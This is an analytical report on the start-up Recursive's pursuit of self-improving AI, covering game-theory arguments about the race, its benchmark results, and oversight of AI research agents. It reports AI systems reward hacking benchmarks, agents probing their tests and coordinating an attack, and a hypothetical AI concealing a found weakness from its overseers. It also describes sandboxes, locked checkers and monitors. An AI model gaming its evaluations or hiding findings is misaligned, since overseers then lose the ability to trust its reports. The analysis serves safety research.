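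The calculation is crude, and it supports waiting only if developers or governments would use the year to make the technology safer. But it shows that even a small improvement in safety could justify a delay. To defend going ahead, a developer who accepts that the risks are tremendous would need some reason to think another year of preparation would reduce them by less than that.

Clune also has to justify self-improving AI in particular. AI developed by human researchers could bring some of the same cures, perhaps more slowly, so only the additional or earlier benefits count in favour of taking people out of the research.

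### Whether self-improving AI is inevitable

*Plan B for Strong AI* (2020), by the historian Michael Bess, gives the usual grounds for thinking so. Bess argues that very capable machines will give their creators immense power and that arms races are hard to resist. He would welcome an indefinite postponement until such machines were safe, but the historical record makes him doubt that humanity will manage it. However, he describes what will probably happen without effective regulation, which is a weaker claim than inevitability.

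Some of the people building advanced AI also think they have a choice. In November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Clark reprinted in his newsletter a statement asking the US government to support work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Its signatories include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence and chief scientists and co-founders from Google and OpenAI. Their companies are still competing, so the statement is weak evidence that anyone will slow down, but it suggests the signatories think someone can control the pace.

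Clune co-signed the paper in Science that urged governments to be ready to halt development. He could believe without contradiction that governments can delay self-improving AI and that somebody will eventually build it. But to justify starting a company in 2026, he needs the stronger claim that others would build it about as soon without him.

The claim also undermines his argument from benefits. If somebody else will build superintelligence anyway, the cures for leukaemia and Alzheimer's will come without Recursive. The company can then take credit only for bringing the benefits sooner or making the technology safer.

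### Conitzer's model of two developers

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) examined this kind of reasoning with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do. He names Recursive as a company that is "all in" on the idea. In October 2026 he attended an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, where some participants described the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither went ahead. Others disagreed, so Conitzer built a model to find out when the description fits.

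Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A developer that starts gets a benefit of 1, and the other gets none of it. Each project also causes an expected damage of *r*, which both developers suffer equally. Conitzer considers two extremes, one where two projects do twice the damage and one where the second adds nothing. Developer A's payoffs are as follows, and B's are the mirror image:

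| What the developers do | A's payoff if the risks add up | A's payoff if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Both start | 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r* |
| Only A starts | 1 − *r* | 1 − *r* |
| Only B starts | −*r* | −*r* |
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 |

If the risks add up, A gains 1 − *r* by starting, whatever B does. A should therefore start when *r* is below 1 and wait when it is above 1. Both developers prefer a world in which both start to one in which neither does only if 1 − 2*r* is above zero, which means that *r* is below ½. Conitzer gives an example from each range:

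| Level of risk | Conitzer's example | Each developer's payoff if both start | Best choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* below ½ | *r* = ¼ | ½ | Start | Both gain |
| *r* between ½ and 1 | *r* = ¾ | −½ | Start | Both lose, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma |
| *r* above 1 | *r* = 3/2 | −2 | Wait | Neither starts, and both get 0 |

In the last case, a developer can't justify starting by saying that somebody else will do it anyway, because starting hurts the developer more than it helps, even if its rival has already started. Conitzer reports that most people at the event would have put *r* far above 3/2.

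The excuse is stronger if a second project adds no danger. That would be the case, for example, if self-improving AI either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. With *r* at 3/2, if B starts, A gets −½ by joining in and −3/2 by waiting, so A should start. If B waits, A gets −½ by starting and 0 by waiting, so A should wait too. It is therefore stable for both to start or for both to wait, though each developer is better off when neither starts. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt.

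Conitzer compares it to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and if the house is as flammable as they fear, a single candle will burn it down. Neither would light one if they lived there alone. But a neighbour who expects the other to light candles might as well enjoy some too, because the house will burn either way.

Conitzer finds it odd that anyone would end up there, when they could obviously leave the candles unlit. His best explanation is that the neighbours had always lit tiny candles without trouble, and carried on out of habit when only very large ones were available. AI developers are likewise used to everyone going ahead with less ambitious projects, so they expect everyone to go ahead with this one. He thinks they should be able to coordinate on waiting. He adds that there may be no sharp moment of decision, but that people could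 create one by defining a clear red line.

### How sure a developer would have to be

The same payoffs show how strong the belief in inevitability has to be. Let *q* be the chance that B starts. If the risks do not add up, A gets 1 − *r* by starting and, on average, −*qr* by waiting. Starting is better only if

*q* > 1 − 1/*r*

At *r* = 3/2, A should start if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will. At *r* = 10 the chance has to be above 90%, and at *r* = 100 above 99%. The more dangerous the technology, the surer a developer must be that somebody else will build it. Clune's position is consistent, since he believes both that the risks are tremendous and that the technology is inevitable. But he needs to be very confident that it is inevitable, and his essay gives no evidence that it is.

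The belief that self-improving AI is inevitable can also be self-fulfilling. If a respected researcher says it is certain to come and starts a well-funded company to build it, other developers have more reason to expect a race and to join it. But a developer that made a credible, verifiable promise to wait would give its rivals a reason to wait too.

The model is very simple. It has two identical developers, while the real race has many. In the model, everyone else on Earth suffers the damage but has no choices to make. The model also leaves out Clune's main claim, that a careful developer is less dangerous than a careless one.

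### What one more developer changes

The obvious objection to Clune's argument is that a new company speeds up the race. It brings in money, hires researchers and produces ideas that others can copy. It also gives rivals another reason to hurry, which leaves everyone less time for safety work.

Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between his two extremes, and the model extends to that case. Suppose B has already started with a risk of *r*, and A's project would add *kr*. A's net gain from joining is then 1 − *kr*. If *r* is 3/2, A benefits from joining as long as *k* is below ⅔.

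But the 1 in that sum is a benefit, such as profit, that A gets only by running its own project. Clune says his aim is to help humanity, and he thinks most of the technology's benefits to humanity will come no matter who builds it. For someone with that aim, joining makes sense mainly if *k* is negative, meaning that A's arrival reduces the total risk.

A careful company might reduce the overall danger by overtaking a careless one and drawing away its staff and customers, sharing its safety methods with other companies, or helping governments write better rules. Being careful isn't enough by itself, because the company's rivals can carry on as before. If they do, even a fairly safe project adds to the danger.

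The best reply available to Clune is that Recursive speeds up AI development very little. It is tiny compared with the largest developers. Without it, its founders could have done similar work at one of them, and its investors might have funded another AI company. People who help build a technology are also better placed to find its faults, and governments are more likely to listen to them. If every researcher who worries about safety stayed away, only those who don't would work in the field.

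This is quite a good defence of a safety-minded engineer who joins a large laboratory, but a weaker defence of Recursive, which exists to pursue a method that its founders think could overtake everyone else's. If the method fails, the company will add little speed to the race but will also have little influence. If it works, Recursive will greatly accelerate the race just when its care matters most. It could improve the balance of benefit and risk by sharing its safety methods and keeping the dangerous parts of its research private. Clune promises to continue developing safety methods but doesn't mention sharing them with competitors.

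Another problem with using inevitability as a reason to build is that it applies just as well after a worrying test result as it did on the day the company started. A team could always tell itself that a less careful rival would carry on if it paused. Without a limit set in advance, the team could use this argument to justify every next step.

### Whether open-ended methods make AI safer

Clune's remaining argument has the best evidence. Rainbow Teaming and the two other methods he cites found faults in language models, and retraining repaired some of them. But people designed all three methods and ran them on ordinary models, without needing AI that improves itself. A company could develop, improve and give away these tools without ever letting an AI system improve itself, so their success supports building better tests but not yet self-improving AI.

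The argument works only in a more ambitious version, in which self-improving AI becomes so good at research that it solves alignment. Conitzer thinks it is sensible to get some help from AI, but calls fully automated alignment research "a contradiction in terms". If people hand over all the remaining work, building the AI that takes it over is their last piece of alignment research, and nobody will be there to correct that AI if its aims are wrong. He considers one possible exception, an AI that could faithfully simulate people and so keep consulting them, but nobody can build that today. He compares relying on the plan for safety to a "Hail Mary", a desperate long throw in American football, but thinks it would be better than nothing if someone starts the process anyway.

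Part of the difficulty is that nobody agrees on what the alignment research would have to prepare for. At the FAR.AI event, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to making sure the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

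Conitzer concluded that they disagreed because they were imagining three different outcomes:

- A much stronger version of today's AI, which hacks systems and proves theorems with ease but acts mainly through computers.
- An AI that also acts directly in the physical world, for example by running factories full of robots, but still reasons in terms people can follow.
- An AI that understands the world in ways people can't grasp at all. Asking for their views would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey.

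Better cybersecurity would help a good deal with the AI on computers but very little with the incomprehensible one. Clune promises to increase safety efforts "as needed", but what is needed also depends on which outcome Recursive expects. Recursive describes its work as "safe" on its website. Conitzer argues that nobody can claim this while people do not understand the risks.

Even if every technology becomes safe through experience, as one could argue, the process can take decades. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) uses the example of commercial aviation, which now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. Deaths per passenger kilometre took 50 years to fall by a factor of roughly 100, although airlines and regulators had strong reasons to hurry throughout. A self-improving system could go through many generations in a fraction of that time, while the institutions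 around it would still work at human speed.

Paul Christiano, the safety researcher, is no more confident about the technical side. In the November interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports his view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. As Patel summarises it, the hope is that AI systems will find the answer during the intelligence explosion. That gives Clune some support, since AI may have to do much of this work whoever builds it. But it also means that developers would be starting the intelligence explosion before anyone had the solution.

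### Socher's case that defenders will win

Socher has long been optimistic about AI. In Fortune's *Why at Least One AI Expert Isn't Worried About AI Taking Over* (2017), he dismissed fears of AI that sets its own goals because there was "no credible research path" towards it. By 2026 he needed a different reason not to worry, because he was leading a company that wanted AI to choose and run its own research.

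Socher, in *AI Safety Paradox*, starts from a familiar worry. An attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to stop every attack, so cheaper intelligence would seem to help attackers more. He argues that it will do the opposite, given these assumptions:

1. The cost of intelligence keeps falling.
2. Any system, such as a computer network or the human body, has a large but finite number of attack routes, *N*<sub>d</sub>.
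3. Attacking or defending one route has a cost, *c*, which is far smaller than either side's budget and depends mostly on the cost of intelligence.
4. Attackers can't cut their costs massively while defenders' costs stay high.

With a budget of *B*<sub>d</sub>, defenders can cover *B*<sub>d</sub>/*c* routes. As *c* approaches zero, that number grows until it reaches *N*<sub>d</sub> and every route is covered. Suppose a network has 1,000 attack routes and its owner can spend $100 million. If finding and closing each route costs $1 million, the owner can close 100, which leaves 900 open to an attacker with only a few million dollars. If the cost falls to $100,000, the owner can close all 1,000, and the attacker's budget no longer matters.

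Socher thinks defenders will usually have more money too, because far more people want to stop a deadly virus than to release one. An attack may remain cheaper than a defence, but he argues that the difference stops mattering as both costs approach zero. He acknowledges that the argument fails if there are infinitely many routes, and invites readers to find other flaws.

In the Thought Economics interview *From Feature Engineering to Superintelligence*, Socher applies this to what he considers his opponents' strongest argument, that someone could use superintelligence to design a virus that spreads silently around the world and then kills everyone at once. He finds such a virus barely credible, but says that if AI could make one cheaply, he would use the same AI to make a vaccine against all such viruses.

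Much of this argument is sensible. Cheap AI can search old software for weaknesses that no human team would have had time to find, and defenders can examine their own systems before an attacker does. This is a good reason to give defenders early access to powerful models, but a much less convincing reason to expect the risk to fall to zero.

### One missed route in a thousand

Covering every route is different from closing every route. Suppose defenders check all 1,000 routes, but each has a 0.1% chance of remaining open because the AI missed a weakness or the repair didn't work. If these failures are independent, the chance that at least one route is open is

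1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

So defenders who succeed 99.9% of the time will still probably leave an opening. To bring the chance below 1%, they would have to cut the failure rate to about one in 100,000 per route. For 40,000 routes, which is Socher's estimate of how many kinds of virus could viably exist, it would have to be about one in four million. He got the estimate from an AI agent made by You.com, his other company.

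An attacker still has to find the opening, so 63% is not the chance of a successful attack. But Socher's argument implies that attackers have the same cheap AI and can search every route too.

Socher could reply that defenders have the resources to check everything again. If each check misses an open route 0.1% of the time and two checks fail independently, both will miss it once in a million times. The chance that any of the 1,000 routes stays open would then be about 0.1%. This is a strong reply if the checks are independent, but repeating a test with the same AI may repeat the same mistake, as Lu, Hu and Clune's repeated runs suggest.

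Even if the number of routes is finite, it may be far too large to test them all. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible 100-word prompts for a chatbot. Defenders can't realistically test every one, so they have to group them into types of attack, and they may miss a type. The number of routes can also change, because each repair changes the system, and an AI that keeps rewriting itself could open new routes in every version.

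Some costs don't depend much on intelligence. Hospitals have to install updates, and companies have to manufacture vaccines and test them on people. Conitzer quotes Anthropic's observation that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use". If testing and production cost only $10 million per virus, countermeasures for 40,000 viruses would cost $400 billion, even if AI designed them for free. If a single vaccine against many viruses is possible, it would be much cheaper, but it would still have to reach billions of people, while a virus spreads by itself.

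Socher's argument is about what happens once costs are close to zero. Before then, there could be a dangerous period in which attackers can afford to find one weakness but defenders can't afford to fix them all. Recursive wants superintelligence to arrive sooner, which could leave defenders less time to prepare for that period.

### When the AI itself has the wrong aims

Socher's essay is about misuse. He describes attackers who have budgets and choose targets, and he treats AI as a tool that either side can use. In the interview, he also responds to the fear that an AI might turn on people by itself.

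Socher first asks why greater intelligence should make an AI want to kill anyone. He argues that such an AI would know it needs people to maintain its servers, so killing them would make no sense. He also dismisses the paperclip scenario, a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips destroys humanity to make more of them. He considers this AI both superintelligent and "super stupid", because it can wipe out humanity but doesn't realise that it needs no more paperclips if nobody wants to buy them.

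He is right that intelligence doesn't automatically bring hostility. Today's language models are also quite good at interpreting what people mean by a request, so a paperclip maker that follows instructions literally is a poor comparison. And an AI that depends on human labour does have a reason to keep people alive.

But the AI in the paperclip scenario could know that nobody wants more paperclips and make them anyway, because its goal is to make paperclips, not to please customers. Socher doesn't answer the orthogonality thesis, the idea in philosophy that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. His point about servers would hold only until robots could do the maintenance, and an AI that needs people might keep them alive without obeying them.

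The larger problem is that his defence depends on the AI being trustworthy. Socher proposes to have a superintelligent AI attack his own systems and then protect them against everything it finds. If that AI has the wrong aims, it could find 1,000 routes, report 999 and keep one for itself. Socher would then have helped it find a weakness he doesn't know about. Cheaper intelligence doesn't solve this, because it gives him no reason to believe the report.

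One possible answer is to have several superintelligences check one another. Vikas Shah, who interviewed Socher, credited him with the idea that this would bring the risk of catastrophe "towards zero". Socher didn't correct him, but he doesn't make that claim in his reply or his essay. He comes closest when he writes that a good outcome is more likely if attackers and defenders have access to the same open-source AI, or to AI of a similar level.

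In a debate that Liron Shapira published as *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, AI entrepreneur Craig Kaplan put the risk of human extinction from AI at 10%. He wants to give personal superintelligence to millions of people and connect the systems in networks, where they could check each other's work faster than people can think. He believes this would cut the risk to less than 0.01%. Shapira asked why the AIs wouldn't cooperate with each other, and whether peaceful ones could survive beside one that tried to conquer everything.

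More systems would mean more defenders but also more possible attackers. If each of ten superintelligences had an independent 5% chance of having dangerous aims, the chance that at least one did would be about 40%. That might be acceptable if the others could reliably contain it. If a single dangerous system could cause a catastrophe, having ten systems would be much worse than having one. One participant in a discussion of *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* on the forum LessWrong argued that people would always need a way to detect the misaligned systems among the aligned ones.

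There is some evidence behind Shapira's question about cooperation. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) describes how the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face coordinated the attack among themselves and exchanged tens of thousands of messages. Those agents came from the same developer, so systems from rival companies might be less likely to help each other, and they would also be less likely to have the same blind spots.

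Even then, the checking works only under Socher's condition that both sides have AI of a similar level. If Recursive succeeded well before anyone else, that condition would no longer hold, and there might be no other system capable of checking its work.

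## June and July 2026: the first results and the reward hacking they exposed

On 11 June 2026, four weeks after its launch, Recursive published the first results from its automated AI research system. The system had set records on three benchmarks but had sometimes cheated. The company's account of the cheating is its most specific public writing on a safety problem. Socher calls the system an early version of the "Eureka Machine", his name for a machine that would eventually make most of humanity's inventions.

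In each loop, the system generates an idea, writes the code, runs an experiment and validates the result, which guides the next idea. It follows many lines of research at once and combines the promising ones. During validation, it checks whether a result came from reward hacking or luck, since the same training program gives a slightly different result each time it runs.

Recursive chose benchmarks with clear measures of success, little random variation and scoring that it could harden against reward hacks. That was sensible for a first test, but it means the results come from the kind of research where cheating is easiest to catch.

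### Three records

| Benchmark | Task | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat Autoresearch | Train a small language model as well as possible in five minutes on one GPU, the type of chip most AI runs on | 0.9372 bits per byte | 0.9109 bits per byte |
| NanoGPT Speedrun | Train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| SOL-ExecBench | Make 235 GPU programs run as close as possible to the hardware's limit | 0.699 | 0.754 |

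Bits per byte measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. The previous NanoChat record came from autoresearch@home, where several dozen people and hundreds of their AI agents work together on Karpathy's autoresearch task. Recursive's system cut the figure by 2.8% after searching for a day or two. One of its most useful changes gave the model lookup tables for pairs and triples of neighbouring chunks of text, which pick up local patterns with little computation. Socher cited this as evidence that the system was doing more than adjusting settings, though the technique resembles existing ones.

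Recursive also started the system from a much plainer model. The system lowered that model's score from 1.059 to 0.9344, narrowly beating the community's best. The company cautioned that this doesn't prove the system rediscovered the community's ideas by itself, because those ideas may already have been in the training data of the language models it uses.

The system cut the NanoGPT time by 2.2 seconds, also about 2.8%. People had set 83 successive records on this benchmark, and Socher's slides describe the system's gain as similar to or larger than recent human ones. In July he said the system could "outperform years of human optimization". Its final time was better than any person had achieved, but most of the total reduction came from people's earlier work.

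On SOL-ExecBench, a score of 0.5 means a program runs as fast as a well-optimised version in PyTorch, a standard AI software library. A score of 1.0 is an estimate of the fastest the hardware could go. The previous best was 0.301 short of that limit, and Recursive gained 0.055:

(0.754 − 0.699) / (1 − 0.699) = 0.055 / 0.301 ≈ 0.18

The system closed 18% of the remaining gap. One category of programs rose from 0.637 to 0.724, but another rose only from 0.746 to 0.761.

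These are real but fairly small improvements to small models and individual programs. They matter for the argument about speed because better training methods and faster chip code make all AI research cheaper, even if the system that produces them doesn't rewrite itself.

### How the search cheated

Some of the programs the system wrote got high scores by exploiting how Recursive measured them. The company responded by tightening its automated checks, and people helped improve the program that detects reward hacks.

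Loopholes like this are hard to avoid because a benchmark has to turn a general aim into exact rules. For example, NanoChat's five-minute limit covers training but excludes startup and compilation time, so a program could gain an advantage by moving some of its work into startup. A GPU program could also save an answer from an earlier run and return it instantly, which would look like a large increase in speed.

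Reward hacking also occurred outside Recursive's system. Before comparing its NanoChat result with the community's best, the company had to remove minor reward hacks from the community's program. The dozens of people in that public project had let them through.

Recursive argued that the evaluator has to get stronger as the search does. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 cheats in a way the checks miss. A search of 1,000 candidates will probably contain no such cheat, but a search of 100,000 will contain about ten. The search keeps whatever scores highest, and an undetected cheat may well score higher than a legitimate solution. A more capable system may also find cheats that are harder to detect, so the rate could rise.

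When a detector catches some cheats, the ones it misses survive, as happened with Ofria's digital organisms. People can recognise that an unfamiliar program defeats the purpose of the test even if it breaks no written rule, and they can then add a check for that trick. But this works only while they can follow what the program does.

Recursive said that holding such systems to the spirit of a task is a "grand challenge". The spirit of a task is what the people who set it would accept if they saw exactly how a program got its score. They can't write all of that down in advance. Engineers might also disagree about some cases, such as whether a program that prepares a useful table during start-up is cheating or well designed.

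The same difficulty is central to alignment. Recursive deserves credit for saying the problem is unsolved when it could have presented only the records. The admission is also striking because the company wants to automate validation along with the rest of research.

SOL-ExecBench has an unusual advantage for catching cheats. A score well above 1.0 would be a clear reason to investigate, because the program would apparently have beaten the hardware's estimated limit. Tests of honesty or good judgement have no such limit, so a new version of an AI system could get an inflated score on a safety test without anyone noticing.

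### Engineers as managers

Socher presented the results at a conference for AI engineers on 1 July. He recalled an old saying from machine translation, "Whenever I fire a linguist, my accuracy goes up", and suggested the same might now be true of AI engineers. He said they would mostly manage an AI that did the engineering, and he expected most of the audience to be excited to give up the "nitty-gritty".

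In June, people at Recursive already had something like this role. They chose the three targets and helped audit the results, while the system came up with the ideas and ran the experiments. Socher acknowledged that the system was improving other programs, not itself. A mistake in a winning program therefore did not automatically become part of the system.

The analogy is flawed because good managers usually know enough about the work to notice when something is wrong. Recursive needed Nvidia's help to check its GPU programs, and Socher said that "pretty much all" held up. A few faulty programs out of 235 would be a minor problem in a speed benchmark, but one faulty change could be serious in a system that rewrites itself.

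Engineers who stop doing the detailed work may also lose the skill they need to check it. Recursive could slow this loss by having people reproduce some of the system's work, much as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. That would take time, and saving time is one of the main reasons to automate the work.

Socher also said that a full Eureka Machine would do research in physics, medicine and other sciences, using a swarm of AI agents that draw on existing knowledge, measurements, simulations and physical laboratories. He said that anything people can simulate, they can verify and then solve with AI. This is too strong, because a simulation can only verify that an idea works in the simulation. A capable search may find errors in the simulator, just as it finds loopholes in a benchmark. Socher's plan does include real experiments, at least as a final step, and they would catch some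 of these mistakes.

At the end of the talk, Socher listed ten "spaces of intelligence" in which AI is still far from its upper limits. One was social intelligence and morality, and another was "Survival & Replication". Safety researchers usually regard an AI's ability to survive and copy itself as a danger to test for, because such an AI would be hard to shut down. He had no time to go through the list, and listing an ability doesn't mean that Recursive plans to build it. Still, the list would have been a natural place to say which abilities the company would prefer its system not to have.

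The control people had in June could also be temporary. GV described a future system that writes its own benchmarks. If that system could also influence its reward-hacking checks, it would write its own tests and help decide what counts as cheating.

### More computing power and more autonomy

On 28 July, Amazon (2026) announced that Recursive would pay $410 million over several years to run its research system on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. The companies also planned to jointly build infrastructure for large-scale automated AI research. Socher spoke of an advantage that would compound as Recursive's "research loops run autonomously."

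"Autonomously" could mean that nobody has to start each experiment, as was probably already the case in June. It could also mean that nobody reviews the results before the system builds on them, which would be a much bigger change. Socher didn't say which he meant, and he didn't explain what closing the loop "properly," as he put it, would involve. The announcement describes no safeguards beyond a passing reference to the security of Amazon's service.

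The sum equals 63% of the $650 million Recursive raised in May, though the company could pay part of it from later funding or revenue. The deal shows how quickly Recursive expected to expand a search that had already exploited flaws in its own scoring, but not how much the company spends on safety, since some of the computing power could go to safety tests. Jason Bennett, who runs AWS's work with start-ups, said the deal would turn "months of sequential research into days of parallel discovery". People would then have days to audit research that used to take months, unless Recursive automated more of the auditing or paused the search until audits were finished.

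### Prime Intellect's 153 runs

Prime Intellect, another AI company, tested a similar kind of research in August. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 autonomous runs with 18 models, and some runs lasted more than a week. The agents worked on a different track of the NanoGPT contest, one that counts training steps rather than seconds. They started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, and the best human result was 2,600.

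The instructions told the agents to "never stop, never ask for input". However, Prime Intellect limited what they could do:

- Each agent worked in a sandbox without internet access and could see only its own folder, the training data and its software. A logged connection to the language model was the only way out.
- To claim a record, an agent had to train its program eight times, using random starting points that it couldn't change.
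- A checking program that the agent couldn't edit accepted the claim only if the average result beat the target by a small margin.
- A separate AI monitor audited every run once an hour.

Prime Intellect added some of these rules because models in earlier runs had gamed the test, for instance by abusing the number of samples to pass the statistical check. The new margin reduced the chance of passing by luck to about one in a thousand per attempt. Even so, an agent that made 700 independent attempts with no real improvement would have about an even chance of passing at least once.

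After hundreds of reports with no cheating or escapes, Prime Intellect switched off the hourly monitor and checked for cheating when it reviewed progress. The monitor could have missed something, but the company published the complete records of the runs, so outsiders can check. Recursive also released material from its June runs so that others could inspect and build on the system's outputs. To work out how often a search cheats, outsiders would also need the candidates that failed the checks.

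The results are fairly encouraging about control. Agents can work for days without human help and stay within limits people set, at least on a narrow task with a locked test. Turning off the hourly monitor was reasonable in that setting but would be riskier with a system that changes between runs.

The agents' instructions slightly overestimated how much results vary by chance, and in 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the variation itself instead of trusting the figure. In 42 of them, the agent also discovered a source of variation that Prime Intellect had deliberately left out. The agents used what they found to do better research, but an AI that can learn this much about its test could also use that knowledge to cheat.

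In another run, an agent found that its code had changed unexpectedly and suspected that one of its helper agents had edited the shared folder. It later told its helpers to analyse the work without editing anything. No harm came of this, but an agent that doesn't know who changed its code can't reliably explain the change to a human reviewer.

Claude Fable 5, the best model in the study, got down to 2,726 steps in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the human record. None of the models produced a fundamentally new method, and Prime Intellect couldn't tell whether this was a limit of the models or of the contest. Recursive's system beat a human record, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the tracks and conditions differ.

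AI agents have done worse at research that isn't judged by a single score. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which researchers from Princeton and elsewhere gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of AI use and computing power. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. Two cases are very few, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. But the agents also ignored explicit instructions, of the kind that Socher's managers would give, about how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long their papers could be.

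### Flint, the first complete model

Recursive's next major publication took automated AI research well beyond small benchmarks. On 21 October the company released Flint, a free coding model that runs on a laptop. According to Recursive's *Introducing Flint*, a "small team of people and agents" built the model in under four months, and the Eureka Machine helped develop nearly every part of it. Infobae's *Una startup liberó un modelo de IA que habría sido construido casi* (2026) reports that Socher told Wired that AI had made and improved almost every aspect of the process.

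In June each task had one main score, but for Flint the system worked on the training data, the training methods, the model's design and the software that runs it, which gave it more ways to introduce a fault. A bad choice of data could affect how a model behaves without lowering its coding scores. People could still inspect the finished model before releasing it, and users can test it.

Recursive guarded against one obvious form of cheating when it evaluated Flint. On a test where the model had internet access, the company counted an answer as a failure if the model had looked up the solution. The model had no internet access on two other coding tests.

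To make Flint small enough for a laptop, the Eureka Machine stored the model's numbers less precisely, then trained the compressed version on its own answers with the original model as the teacher. The compressed model scored within 0.7 points of the original across Recursive's benchmarks. Those benchmarks cover coding and following instructions, but don't measure whether the compressed model refuses harmful requests as often as the original.

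In a self-distillation experiment by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, models lost much of their safe behaviour while keeping their skills, which is a reason to check whether Recursive's compression had the same effect. That loss is much less likely in Recursive's case, because it used a fixed teacher and did not repeat the process over many generations. Comparing refusals before and after compression would settle the question with little effort.

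Flint itself probably adds little to the risk of misuse. It solved 74.2% of the tasks on the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified, while the best models had passed 90% on SWE-bench by the spring. Recursive warns users that Flint may need more guidance than larger models. But anyone can download and modify it, and the company can't take it back. If the Eureka Machine produced a more capable model with a hidden fault, releasing it the same way would make the fault permanent in every copy.

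In an article on the release, *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, Constantin (2026) noted directly under the headline that some researchers fear self-improving AI could slip out of human control. The Next Web, which published the article, had not mentioned safety when it reported the company's launch in May.

Flint is a separate model, so improving it doesn't automatically improve the system that built it. Recursive wants to change that by building a research process that "improves with each model it produces". It could, for example, run the Eureka Machine on models the machine had helped to make. In October, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found that no publicly disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. It also warned that AI research agents have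 an insider's access to a laboratory's code, data and models, so an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence the next AI. This would be a particular danger for Recursive, whose system works on nearly every part of a model.

Recursive later released Flint 1.1, which uses software tools more reliably. ilsoftware.it's *Claude Code gratis e senza cloud* reports that the share of tasks Flint completed in Anthropic's coding tool rose from 67% to 93.5%. As of early December 2026, the company does not appear to have published a separate safety report or a safety framework. Either could usefully include data from its work on Flint, such as how many candidate changes its detector rejected for reward hacking, how many others people caught afterwards, and whether the second number was growing.

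## July to December 2026: the wider dispute and the rules that could reach the company

In July 2026, Clune told Schlak of Der Spiegel that the chance of AI improving itself was about 10% within two years and 50% within five. He thought the field was where image generation had been a decade earlier, with a solution available for every remaining obstacle and only refinement left.

Clune's odds are much lower than the 60% or more that Clark gave Axios in May for the end of 2028. If Clune's estimate rises steadily between his two dates, it reaches only about one in six by then. The two may have been estimating different things, since Clark asked only for a system that could build one successor. Zittrain told the Harvard Gazette in October that anyone who claims a firm timetable is "deluded or selling something". Clune gave odds rather than a timetable, but his company depends on investors, and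 Schlak remarked that they would see the five-year odds as a worthwhile bet.

Even the lower figure is high for safety planning. Clune calls the technology's risks tremendous and estimates a one-in-ten chance that it will exist by July 2028, so Recursive would need working safeguards well before then.

### Yang's two missing steps

Schlak contrasted Clune's optimism with the doubts of Zitong Yang, who was about to join OpenAI. Yang gave two reasons why self-improvement still depends on people. First, people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve. A system that truly taught itself would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence, and would divide that into smaller tasks itself. Second, AI isn't good enough at judging its own results, and Yang called verification "the real gap" on the way to autonomous systems.

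Recursive's June results fit this description. People chose three targets with clear scores and helped catch the cheating. The founders were guarded about their methods when Schlak wrote about them, so outsiders can't tell whether they have a way to close the gap.

Yang's objection is only partly reassuring. If a system can't recognise a good result, the loop may stop, which is safe. But a developer could also keep the loop running with a weak check, and the system would then build on results that only looked good.

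*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June, includes data relevant to both of Yang's points. The company deliberately picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's answer 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best of April 2026. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' answers only about 20% of the time.

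Anthropic also gave figures for the scalable oversight experiment Clark had cited, in which a weak model supervises a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The AI agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, the two jobs that Yang thinks AI can't yet do.

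### What a pause would require

Clune's case for founding Recursive relies on the claim that self-improving AI is inevitable. Anthropic, which is much closer to building it, wrote that it "is not inevitable". Anthropic described three possible futures: progress could stall, AI could do most of the research while people set its direction, or AI could build its own successors. It thought the second was most likely on current evidence.

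Anthropic also said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the most advanced development. It expected to take part if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way that everyone could verify. An agreement would have to include well-resourced laboratories in several countries and specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Checking would be difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. One company could stop alone at once, but Anthropic thought this would mostly just change who was in the lead.

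That condition makes Anthropic's promise fairly weak for now, because nobody has built the means of verification. An agreement among frontier developers would also probably not include Recursive, a start-up with a laptop-sized model. Yet Recursive is looking for a method that could take it past those developers, and a pause would give it time to catch up. An agreement to pause self-improvement would therefore have to cover anyone seriously attempting it, whatever the size of their current models.

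### The September call to slow down

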